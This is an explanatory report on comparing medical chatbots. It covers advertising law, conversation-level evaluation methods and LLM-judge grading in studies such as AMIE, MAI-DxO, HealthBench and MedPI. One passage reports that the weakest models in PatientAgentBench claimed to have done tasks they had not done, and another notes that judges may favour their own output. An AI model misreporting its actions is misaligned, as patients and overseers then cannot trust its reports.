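A second law, the Medical Device Regulation, applies if the chatbot is a medical device, which generally includes software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating individual patients. Article 7 bans advertising that may mislead users or patients about a device's purpose, safety or performance by claiming functions that the device lacks, giving a false impression about diagnosis or treatment, failing to mention a likely risk, or suggesting uses outside the purpose for which the device passed its assessment. A company couldn't lawfully advertise that a tool assessed only for skin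 rashes also detects pneumonia, even if the tool had detected pneumonia accurately in a test.

Advertising can also help bring a chatbot under this regulation, because the regulation defines a device's intended purpose partly by its maker's promotional material. If a company calls its chatbot "general wellness information" in the terms of use but "better at diagnosis than Chatbot B" in an advertisement, the advertisement is evidence that the chatbot is intended for diagnosis.

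### Who has to prove a cross?

Suppose a company publishes a table that gives Chatbot B a cross for "reads the health record". The company's staff read B's manual and found no mention of the feature, but they didn't try the product.

| Who objects | Who must prove what |
|---|---|
| The FTC | The FTC must show that the company lacked a reasonable basis when it published the cross |
| B's maker, under the Lanham Act | B's maker must show that B does read records, or that the table misleads buyers in some other way |
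| B's maker, if the table says "based on our tests" | B's maker can instead show that the tests don't support the cross |
| A court or authority in the EU | It can order the company to justify the cross, and treat it as inaccurate if the company can't |

Under the Lanham Act, B's maker would also have to show that the feature matters to buyers and that the false cross has harmed the company or is likely to. B's maker should be able to prove easily that the feature exists by demonstrating it. A cross for "accurate diagnosis" would be much harder to disprove, since the two companies would first have to agree on what counts as accurate.

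American courts may allow a company to sue over a competitor's criticism of its product. DoubleVerify, which checks whether real people see online advertisements, sued a competitor over a report that it had missed automated traffic. It alleged that the report presented 115 screenshots as examples involving its customers, but that at least 62 had no apparent connection to it. The court let most of the case proceed, according to *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims* (2026). The author of a table that wrongly marks a rival's chatbot as lacking a feature could face the same kinds of claim, including defamation.

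The company could avoid most of the risk by replacing the cross with "not mentioned in B's manual, August 2026". It can prove that statement by keeping a copy of the manual. Pabau's caption partly does this by citing vendors' documentation and the month of review. The date also helps if B adds the feature in October, although the company should still correct the table once it finds out.

If a table gives B a half-mark for "partial" support without defining the term, B's maker might struggle to prove in the United States that the rating is false. In the EU, the vagueness would count against the company that published the table, because others can't verify the rating.

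### Claims that the law rarely reaches

Vague praise, which American lawyers call puffery, needs no evidence because no reasonable buyer would treat it as a fact. "The chatbot doctors love" is probably puffery. It is hard to predict what a court will consider puffery, even for safety claims. One US court treated "higher standard of safety" as puffery in a case about child car seats. Another found that "cheaper and way better quality than Shein", a claim about the online retailer Temu, was specific enough to potentially be proved false (*Temu's "cheaper and way better quality than Shein" claims were potentially falsifiable*, 2026). A claim that names a rival and a quality is harder to dismiss as puffery.

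Academic papers have more protection than advertisements. In *ONY*, a federal appeals court held that scientific conclusions from non-fraudulent data aren't false advertising if the authors describe their data and methods accurately and scientists still legitimately disagree about the subject. The protection also covered a press release about the article. The judge in the Bayer case discussed *ONY* at length but left open how far the protection reaches beyond academic settings, so a company that copies a table from a paper onto its sales page shouldn't assume that the table is still protected.

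Enforcement is often slower than the pace at which products change. Thirteen months passed between Doximity's counterclaims and the news of the settlement, while ChatGPT had three health-relevant models in about five months of 2026. The FTC normally asks companies for their evidence in private, so buyers may not know that it doubts a claim. Companies can also complain to the advertising industry's own review body, but its decisions are only recommendations. When Verizon challenged T-Mobile's savings claims there, the body recommended that T-Mobile drop them, and its appeal board later found that T-Mobile had not made a genuine attempt to comply with parts of the decision. It took a court order to stop a later version of the campaign, according to *Court enjoins T-Mobile’s “Save over $1000” campaign for comparing apples to oranges*.

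Enforcement also varies within the EU because each member state decides which courts or authorities apply the directive, but the conditions for comparisons are the same throughout. A company that sells the same chatbot in Boston and Berlin may be able to keep its test report private in Boston, but in Berlin it has to tell readers where they can check the comparison.

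## How can whole conversations be compared, instead of single answers?

A company that advertises its chatbot as better at consultations needs evidence from consultations. Consultations are harder to compare than answers to a set question, because two systems will ask the same patient different questions and their conversations will soon diverge.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a test on difficult hospital cases. A patient being treated for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer and become intoxicated. OpenAI's o3 model, now out of date, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system running on the same model, asked the patient about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted swallowing it, a targeted test supported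 this, and the system reached the right diagnosis for $795.

A grader can't compare these conversations message by message, because the question about hand sanitizer in one has no counterpart in the other. Researchers can hold only the case constant, meaning the opening complaint, the facts for the system to discover and the correct diagnosis. They then score the result of each conversation, and sometimes how the system reached it.

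They can turn a case into a test in four ways, which differ mainly in who answers the chatbot's questions.

| Method | Who answers the chatbot | What every system shares | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transcript | Nobody, since the conversation is already written | Every word before the graded reply | The chatbot's own questions |
| Simulated patient | A language model with a case file | The facts and the model's instructions | Some of the ways real people behave |
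| Patient actor | A trained person with a script | The script | Large numbers, and illnesses that nobody can act |
| Real patient | Someone who needs care | At best, a similar mix of patients | Control over the case, and often a certain diagnosis |

### A fixed transcript

Researchers write or collect a conversation, cut it off after one of the patient's messages, give it to every system and grade only the next reply. HealthBench uses this method with 5,000 conversations. Because every system responds to the same messages, the replies are easy to compare, and researchers can rerun the test cheaply whenever a new model appears.

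The disadvantage is that someone else has already asked the questions. Suppose the transcript establishes that a patient's headache came on within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. A chatbot that would never have asked about this is given the fact anyway, so one that would have asked in its first message gets no credit for it. Early mistakes also can't lead to later ones. In a real consultation, a chatbot that doesn't ask about allergies in its second message may recommend the wrong antibiotic in its tenth.

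The scoring criteria may not work for other conversations either. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report in *PatientAgentBench* that only 14% of HealthBench's criteria are reusable across cases. This is a problem when each system creates its own transcript, though not when every system answers the same message.

A fixed transcript is still a good way to test how a chatbot responds at a specific point in a conversation. If researchers want to know what a chatbot does when a patient mentions suicide in the sixth message, they need every chatbot to reach that message.

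### Simulated patients

A language model can play the patient in a live conversation, using a case file, as in the test of Doctorina. Graders then score the transcript, the final diagnosis or both.

CRAFT-MD, published in January 2025, was an influential early test of chatbots in whole conversations. Harvard Medical School's *Researchers design a more realistic test to evaluate AI’s clinical communication skills* reports that all four models tested did well on exam-style questions but diagnosed less accurately in conversation. Those models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots.

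Later tests are much larger. In *MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026), nine models held a total of 7,097 conversations with 366 simulated patients. Each patient had an invented health record, a set of memories and an emotional state, which another model updated after every message from the "doctor". LLM judges scored the conversations on up to 105 dimensions, from choosing tests to adapting to the patient. GPT-5, which has since been replaced, was one of the strongest models in the study but scored only 60–70% on core medical competence.

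Fajardo and colleagues aimed for up to three conversations between each model and each patient, because even the same pair won't have the same conversation twice. That would have been 9,882 conversations, but technical problems reduced the number, especially for Google's MedGemma. Such gaps are worth checking for in any comparison, because if a system tends to crash during long or complicated consultations, leaving out the crashes makes it look better than it is.

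All nine models also received the same short instruction to act as a doctor, and none had outside tools, so the results compare models rather than products.

PatientAgentBench, from Amazon's health AI team, tests whether a chatbot can act for a patient as well as talk to one. It gives each model 15 simulated tools for tasks such as booking appointments and managing prescriptions. Vatanparvar and colleagues ran ten models on the same 1,200 scenarios and scored every conversation on the same 102 criteria. The criteria have to be general enough to fit any conversation, so one might be whether the chatbot checked how urgent a problem was, regardless of the words it used or the message in which it did so.

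Comparing whole conversations can reveal differences in judgment that a test of tool use would miss. For example, two hypothetical chatbots receive the same request for an appointment, and both use the booking tool correctly. One books straight away, while the other first asks about the symptoms, notices a possible drug interaction and arranges an urgent video visit. Among the models actually tested, this kind of judgment varied most, with pass rates from 32% for the weakest to 88% for the strongest. The weakest models also claimed to have done things they hadn't done. On clinical safety and accurate use of the tools, the leading models failed in only 1–3% of cases.

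#### When the case file has no answer

No case file can cover everything a chatbot might ask. Nori and colleagues faced this problem when they turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into conversations. Their "gatekeeper", a language model with access to the full case, released each fact only when a doctor or an AI system asked for it. At first it replied "Not Available" if the case didn't mention a test. This gave the doctor or system a clue that the original doctors hadn't needed the test, and it discouraged other reasonable ways of reaching the diagnosis.

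The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent results that were consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, real and invented, and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but judged that none revealed the diagnosis. However, two systems that order the same unrecorded test might receive different invented results. Researchers could avoid this by saving each invented result and reusing it for every later system.

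The gatekeeper answered in clinical language, like a medical record, so the evaluation measured the choice of questions and tests more than the ability to talk to a patient. A simulated patient who speaks like a layperson makes the task more realistic, but may still be too helpful. Fajardo and colleagues criticize earlier simulations in which patients cooperated too readily or revealed important facts too soon. If a patient answers "Anything else?" with a complete list of symptoms, a chatbot that asks vague questions will do as well as one that asks good ones.

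#### When a person uses the chatbot

Real users can also lower a chatbot's performance in ways a simulated patient may not. In a randomized study from Oxford, Bean and colleagues found that members of the public did far worse with chatbots than the chatbots did alone. A person may leave out the most important symptom, misunderstand a question or ignore good advice, so a chatbot's score alone doesn't show how well people will do when they use it.

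Testing with simulated patients instead of real users could also change which of two chatbots wins. Suppose Chatbot A makes better diagnoses from complete information, but Chatbot B is better at getting information from confused users. A would probably win with an articulate simulated patient, and B might win with the public. To find out which works better with the public, researchers could randomly assign people to A or B and score what each person decides to do, such as calling an ambulance or waiting until Monday, instead of what the chatbot wrote.

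### Patient actors

Medical schools have long tested students' consultation skills with the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which trained actors play scripted patients and examiners score each student against the same criteria. This method is easy to adapt to AI. An actor plays a case once with each system and once with a doctor, and clinicians who weren't involved score the recordings.

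Google has tested its research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) in this way for several years. In early studies, AMIE and primary care doctors consulted with actors by text chat, and AMIE's diagnoses were at least as good as the doctors'. The newest study, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, August 2026), moved the consultations to video and used 15 actors and 100 cases. The actors presented each case to AMIE by video, to AMIE by text and to one of ten doctors by video. Twenty other doctors scored the consultations, partly with a 20-point checklist for each case.

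| | AMIE by video | Doctors by video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis in the top three | 98% | 90% |
| Checklist: taking the history | 86% | 78% |
| Checklist: planning treatment | 79% | 67% |
| Checklist: observing and examining the patient | 74% | 47% |
| Checklist: overall | 83% | 68% |

The difference in the top three diagnoses could be due to chance, but the other differences in the table were statistically significant. AMIE's video consultations averaged 8.9 minutes and the doctors' averaged 9.3, so AMIE taking longer doesn't explain these differences.

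The largest gap by far was in observing and examining the patient. AMIE regularly asked the actors to perform simple examinations on camera, such as holding out their arms, whereas the doctors often relied on questions. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the doctors were following habits from the clinic, where they can examine patients by hand. They also call for more research on whether these video examinations are necessary and worth the patient's time. The overall gap therefore depends partly on how many checklist points the researchers gave to examination.

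The text version of AMIE scored 75% on the checklists overall, compared with 83% for the video version and 68% for the doctors. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as the video version's, so seeing the patient seldom seems to have changed the diagnosis in these cases. A company that advertised the 83% as proof that video improves diagnosis would be misreading the study.

Actors can also report how a consultation felt. They preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining their condition. They leaned toward the doctors for building rapport, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They could tell AMIE from the doctors by its synthetic voice.

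The main limitation is that actors can play only certain illnesses. They can't produce a rash, for example, so the study left out skin conditions. The actors were between 20 and 75 years old, and Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that older people with several illnesses were hard to represent. Actors also generally follow the script. AMIE didn't notice when one of them moved the left knee instead of the right during an examination, and untrained patients probably make such mistakes more often.

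Actors are also expensive. The main study had 300 consultations, compared with more than 7,000 in MedPI. Fajardo and colleagues argue that tests with actors therefore work more like occasional audits, while developers need a test they can repeat after every change. Developers can use both methods, with simulated patients for routine testing and actors for the version they plan to release.

### Real patients

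*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand, while a physician watched and could stop the conversation. AMIE asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The patient's doctor received the transcript and then saw the patient as usual. Eight weeks later, three physicians read the medical records to establish the final diagnosis.

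One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them went to the appointment. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. It was among the first three in 75% and at the top in 56%. Blinded physicians found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the overall quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

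These results come from real illnesses, but they are harder to interpret as a contest between AMIE and doctors. The doctors could examine patients and read their medical records, which AMIE could not do. They also had AMIE's transcript, so the study in effect compared AMIE with doctors who had AMIE's help. In 57% of 44 surveys from doctors who had been able to look at AMIE's material, the doctor said the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did. The patients had also already practiced telling their story.

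The correct answer was also less certain than in a scripted case. A diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for 46 patients. For the other 52, the diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgment, and sometimes that clinician was the doctor in the comparison. Many urgent care problems go away on their own, so nobody learns exactly what they were.

The patients weren't a random sample of the clinic either. The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed to take part. The researchers excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems, and patients had to use a computer rather than a phone. Participants tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. After 50 conversations, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow, so the published results combine two versions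 of the system.

Despite these problems, the study found that patients rated AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies, particularly on trust. Fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors have no private information at stake, so their trust ratings are only guesses about how patients will feel.

The Boston study had no second chatbot. Researchers who want to compare two can't send each patient to both, because the patient will tell the story differently the second time and may repeat what the first chatbot suggested. They can assign each patient to one chatbot at random, which makes the two groups similar on average but requires many more people. If one chatbot finds the right diagnosis in 75% of cases and the other in 80%, a study needs about 1,100 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.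 A test with scripted cases can use far fewer cases because both chatbots are given the same ones.

### Checking the order of the questions

A correct diagnosis doesn't show that the conversation was safe. A chatbot might guess correctly after two questions, or ask about emergency symptoms only after telling the patient to rest at home. *All Required, In Order* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that divides a conversation into phases and checks whether the system covered every required item in the right order. The method also shows clinicians the evidence for each item. The paper demonstrates it on two tasks, taking a respiratory history and checking a patient's insurance benefits.

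The method suits conversations that differ in wording and length. In this invented example, two chatbots talk to the same patient with a cough and fever:

| Required step | Chatbot P | Chatbot Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about trouble breathing | Message 1 | Message 4 |
| Ask about drug allergies | Message 3 | Message 5 |
| Recommend a treatment | Message 6 | Message 2 |
| All steps covered? | Yes | Yes |
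| Treatment comes last? | Yes | No |

Both chatbots would get full marks on an ordinary checklist. But a patient who stopped reading after Chatbot Q's second message would have a treatment suggestion that didn't take their breathing or allergies into account.

Clinicians have to decide which steps are required and which can come in any order. They also need a rule for facts that the patient volunteers. If a patient begins with "I'm allergic to penicillin", a chatbot shouldn't lose a point for not asking about it. A chatbot also gets no credit under a list of required questions for asking an unusual question that solves a case. Few lists for alcohol withdrawal would include a question about hand sanitizer, so researchers need to score the diagnosis as well as the steps.

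### What is a fair human comparison?

Whether a chatbot beats doctors depends on which doctors took part and what they were allowed to do. A study can put both under the same conditions or let each work in the usual way. Studies of AMIE have used both approaches.

In the early studies, the doctors had to use text chat because AMIE did. This gave both sides the same information and the same way to ask for more. But most doctors are more used to talking to patients in person, by phone or by video, and Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that text-based studies may underestimate doctors' abilities. A doctor who types slowly or relies on hearing a patient's tone of voice could be rated below AMIE without being a worse doctor.

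Brodeur and colleagues tried to make what they call a "fair" comparison by having AMIE use text chat while doctors saw patients in person or by video. This setup is closer to the choice a patient faces, but it makes the result harder to explain. If the doctors do better, the reason could be their judgment, the physical examination or the medical record.

The video study tried to combine the two approaches. Doctors could see and hear the patient, but because AMIE had no face, they had to turn off their own cameras to keep their appearance from affecting the ratings. The researchers concede that this made the consultations less realistic, because eye contact and facial expressions help build trust. The doctors' rapport results may therefore be too low, but there is less reason to doubt their diagnosis results. The researchers could have measured the effect by adding a group of doctors with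 their cameras on.

#### Microsoft's difficult cases

Microsoft's comparison drew stronger objections. In the 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed about 80% of the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases in one configuration and 85.5% in its most accurate one. Twenty-one American and British generalists averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. They worked alone and couldn't use search engines, language models or other online sources. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* highlighted these restrictions and the lack of access to colleagues, textbooks and specialists.

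Nori and colleagues imposed the ban because the cases were available online, so a doctor could have searched for the symptoms and found the published answer. Search engines might also have shown an AI-generated summary, and the study would then have compared one AI system with another. But doctors look things up in ordinary practice, and the researchers acknowledged that the ban made the test less realistic.

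The version published in *Science* in October 2026 addressed this objection by including doctors who could use textbooks and online references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, these doctors scored 36%, compared with 22% for doctors without references and 83% for MAI-DxO. References therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap between doctors and MAI-DxO. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

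*Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) points out that specialists or teams usually handle cases as difficult as those in the journal, which leaves the choice of doctors open to criticism. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, but the test counted only the generalist's own diagnosis. Nori and colleagues (2025) argued that no single doctor could be expected to master such a wide range of cases, and asked whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or whole hospital teams.

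Both comparisons can be useful. A remote clinic with one generalist and no specialists nearby would learn most from the 36% figure. A university hospital would need to know how MAI-DxO compares with its specialists working together, which the study doesn't measure. In the most accurate 2025 configuration, several simulated panels of doctors worked on each case and another panel chose the final answer, so a group of doctors who could confer would have been a closer match.

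The journal's cases also favor a system that suggests rare diseases. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the 2025 study couldn't measure false alarms. A system that did well on these cases might order too many tests for ordinary patients with headaches. Nagda and colleagues included some patients whose complaints had already gone away, which at least gives a system the chance to find nothing wrong.

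A buyer also needs to compare MAI-DxO with the underlying model alone. In 2025, o3 alone got 78.6% of the cases right, and MAI-DxO's standard version, running on o3, got 81.9%. The larger benefit was the lower estimated cost of tests, which fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Сизов reports that stronger underlying models also account for much of the improvement in the newer study. A hospital that already has access to the same model would gain much less from MAI-DxO than the comparison with doctors (36% versus 83%) suggests.

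Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital whose primary care practice tested AMIE. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. If the physicians don't see MAI-DxO's conclusions first, the study will avoid one of the main problems with the AMIE comparison.

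## Who should grade the conversations, and how should the ratings be analysed?

Specialists, general physicians, patients or language models can grade two chatbots' conversations with the same patients, using a rubric, a rating scale or a pairwise comparison. The choice of grader, the grading method and the analysis of the ratings can each change which chatbot ranks higher.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

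Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each HealthBench conversation. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something the answer should do, and as little as −10 if it describes an error. A language model, originally GPT-4.1, checks whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for every criterion met, divided by the maximum possible points (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026, *JHealthBench-L*).

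Here are two invented answers to a patient with chest pain:

| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance | +10 | Met | Met |
| Asks whether the pain spreads to the arm | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain words | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests taking a relative's heart tablets | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 10 ÷ 18 = 56% | 10 ÷ 18 = 56% |

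The second answer could hurt someone, but it scores the same as the first because its extra question and plain wording offset the dangerous advice. VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, prevents this because the worst behavior on each dimension determines the rating.

A single HealthBench conversation can score below zero, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) points out. The overall score is the average across conversations, but a negative average becomes zero. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues tested open models on HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations. Three of the models scored exactly 0.0, so the published scores don't show which of them was worst.

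A score also depends on whether the criteria are right. *Position* (2026), a critique of medical AI research, compares 1,135 criteria from a newer version of the benchmark with clinical guidelines. It finds that the guidelines support 881 and contradict 28. Whether a criterion is right can also depend on the country, for instance when it names an emergency number or a cough syrup whose ingredients differ. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 consultations for Japan and compared the results with a plain translation. The grader's verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when it simply graded again. The ranking of 18 models stayed roughly the same, so a ranking can be stable even when many verdicts are wrong.

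### Current scores

HealthBench no longer separates current models well. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) tested eight models on it, from small open ones to GPT-6 Astra, and dropped the benchmark because the models' scores were so close. The study kept its successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions.

At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional, and the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Answers written by physicians scored 43.7. OpenAI built the benchmark and ran the test. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* adds that about a third of the cases came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and that the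 hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. A score of 59 therefore doesn't mean the product handles 59% of ordinary questions well.

By November 2026, newer models had scores like these:

| HealthBench Professional | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Psychiatry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
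| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 | 30.0 |

Gemini and DeepSeek are within two points of each other on clinical decisions but 30 points apart on safety and ethics. GPT-5.4 graded all these answers. Language models used as judges can favor their own output, as *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) notes, so the choice of grader may account for part of GPT-6 Astra's lead.

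### How much does the automatic grader matter?

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two models grade the same HealthBench answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They compared the results with the score OpenAI had published for gpt-oss-120b with the same settings.

| Grader | Score for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's own run) | 53.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 |

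A company that compared its own Qwen-graded score with a rival's published score could gain 16 points without improving its chatbot. Subtracting a constant wouldn't fix this. On a subset with more general criteria, Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1, giving 84.2 instead of 90.6.

Good agreement with physicians doesn't prevent the problem either. Researchers usually measure a HealthBench grader with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. Random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. GPT-4.1 reached 0.709 and Gemma 0.698, while physicians compared with one another reached 0.672 in the Gemma test. Both models match physicians on this measure, yet the scores they gave gpt-oss-120b differ by seven points. One likely reason is that the physicians' verdicts cover only 34 general criteria, whereas Gemma was lenient on the thousands of other criteria, each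 specific to one conversation.

Scores on some benchmarks depend less on the grader. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, three graders' average scores for the same 200 cases differed by less than 3%. Authors can check this for their own test by grading a sample with a second model.

Length is another problem, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. One published correction subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' version of Gemma-3-27B beat Google's MedGemma 56.2 to 54.8 before this correction, but lost 45.9 to 48.1 after it.

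### When doctors disagree

OpenAI also collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether answers met HealthBench criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the items. They mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones.

Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Most of the rest came from the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Researchers may gain more from writing clearer cases than from replacing their graders. However, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

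Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but the test was weak because each physician's specialty had to be inferred from the cases they had graded. A general physician can judge whether a chatbot should have sent a patient to the hospital, but may not notice a wrong chemotherapy dose.

The VERA-MH study compared professions more directly. One psychologist and two counselors or therapists rated each of 90 simulated conversations about mental health and suicide risk. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. They split two to one on 113 items, and the psychologist was the one who disagreed on only seven of them. If all three raters had been equally likely to dissent, the psychologist would have done so on about 38. This suggests that the psychologists' ratings were closer to the group's view, though not necessarily more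 correct.

The most common disagreement, 27.5% of the total, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". With one grader per conversation, only one of these ratings would have been recorded.

The language model used as the main judge had an agreement of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority view, which is easier to match than individual ratings because it evens out individual quirks. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77. When the researchers treated the judge as a fourth rater, agreement among all four was 0.76, so it was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with one another. Four different judge models caught 77–85% of the behavior that the clinicians' majority considered highly harmful, so a company that relied on one of them alone would miss roughly one in five of the worst failures. The researchers and clinicians worked mainly for Spring Health,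 the company that developed the test.

### Narrow questions and broad ratings

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of rating in a study of video consultations. Ten resident physicians played patients in 20 scenarios. They talked to primary care doctors, Google's AI co-clinician, a simpler version of it and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, then graded each consultation themselves. They scored narrow items written for the case 0, 1 or 2, such as whether the doctor asked a patient with back pain about fever. They also rated broad qualities, such as empathy, from 1 to 5.

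Two different actors played ten of the scenarios, so the researchers could check whether both ranked the doctors and the two main AI systems in the same order. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| What the actors graded | Kind of rating | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| All case-specific items together | 0–2 items, added up | 0.915 |
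| History taking | 0–2 items, added up | 0.878 |
| Warning signs | 0–2 items, added up | 0.713 |
| Triage | 0–2 items, added up | 0.545 |
| Asking about family history | 1–5 rating | 0.862 |
| Empathy | 1–5 rating | 0.438 |
| Explaining information clearly | 1–5 rating | 0.144 |
| Addressing the patient's concerns | 1–5 rating | −0.063 |

The narrow items were generally more reproducible, but the format probably wasn't the only reason. Adding up several items smooths out mistakes, whereas each broad rating is a single number. The rating for family history was also fairly reproducible, perhaps because it is almost a factual question. The two actors had separate conversations instead of grading the same recording, so some of the differences between their ratings may reflect what the doctors and AI systems did.

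The broad ratings also missed clinical problems. AI co-clinician trailed the doctors by about eight points on the overall quality of its management plans (82% against their 90%), but by 19 points on the case-specific treatment items and 20 on warning signs. In the depression scenario, it didn't properly check for thoughts of self-harm.

Clarity and empathy still matter even when graders disagree about them. Patients can report whether they understood the advice and felt heard, which a doctor reading the transcript can only guess. The Boston test of AMIE showed that actors are a poor substitute for patients. But patients usually can't tell whether a diagnosis is right, so their ratings should be reported alongside clinicians' ratings, not averaged with them.

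### Rubric or pairwise comparison?

In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) argue for grading with rubrics. They tested three models on five difficult scenarios with 184 criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The models met 80–90% of the trivial criteria but only 32–42% of the critical ones. For example, none explained that a doctor must weigh the benefits of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, against its risk in asthma. Ismail and colleagues suspect that graders comparing the answers in pairs would have found them all fluent and plausible.

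They also had three language models grade the answers, and these matched the experts on 92.8%, 93.7% and 94.6% of 552 verdicts. The experts had marked about 62% of the criteria as not met, so marking every criterion "not met" would have produced only about 62% agreement. When at least two of the models' verdicts differed from an expert's, the expert reviewed the verdict again and could change it. This may have corrected real mistakes, but it also meant the final verdicts weren't independent of the models.

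A rubric covers only what its author thought of. If a chatbot invents a drug interaction that no criterion mentions, it may lose no points, while a doctor comparing two answers could notice the error. But doctors often disagree about which answer is better. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues analysed 1,325 pairs of answers that at least two clinicians had compared. The clinicians who compared a given pair all agreed in only 576 cases (43%). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.22 for two clinicians judging the same pair.

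Kappa between the main LLM judge and the clinicians' majority view was 0.36 on all the pairs, but about 0.6 on the pairs where the clinicians were unanimous. A company could quote either figure, but the higher one leaves out the cases that are hardest to judge.

An LLM judge's verdict can also change when the two answers swap places. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. Even so, the win rate of one of their medical models against its original version was 34% with one judge and 71% with another. A stronger model isn't always a better judge, either. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the clinicians less often than any of the smaller open models they tested did.

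Graders can combine a rubric with pairwise comparison. The rubric can check for specific dangers, and the comparison can pick up what the rubric missed. Pairwise comparison alone isn't enough to assess safety, since a tie could mean that both answers were excellent or both were dangerous.

### What an average can hide

Suppose doctors rate ten answers from each of two systems on a scale from 1 (dangerous) to 4 (excellent), where 3 means acceptable. System A gets ten 3s. System B gets six 4s and four 2s.

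| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Rated 2 or higher | 100% | 100% |
| Rated 3 or higher (acceptable) | 100% | 60% |
| Rated 4 (excellent) | 0% | 60% |

B has the higher average, but four of its ten answers are unacceptable. As with partial labels, the winner also depends on how many points the lower rating gets. If a 2 counted as 1 point, B's average would fall to 2.8 and A would win.

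Ordinal regression compares ratings without assuming that the steps are equal. It considers each boundary on the scale, such as the one between 2 and 3, and estimates how much a system changes the odds of a rating above it. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The usual formula is:

log(odds of a rating above *k*) = *b* × *s* − *c*ₖ

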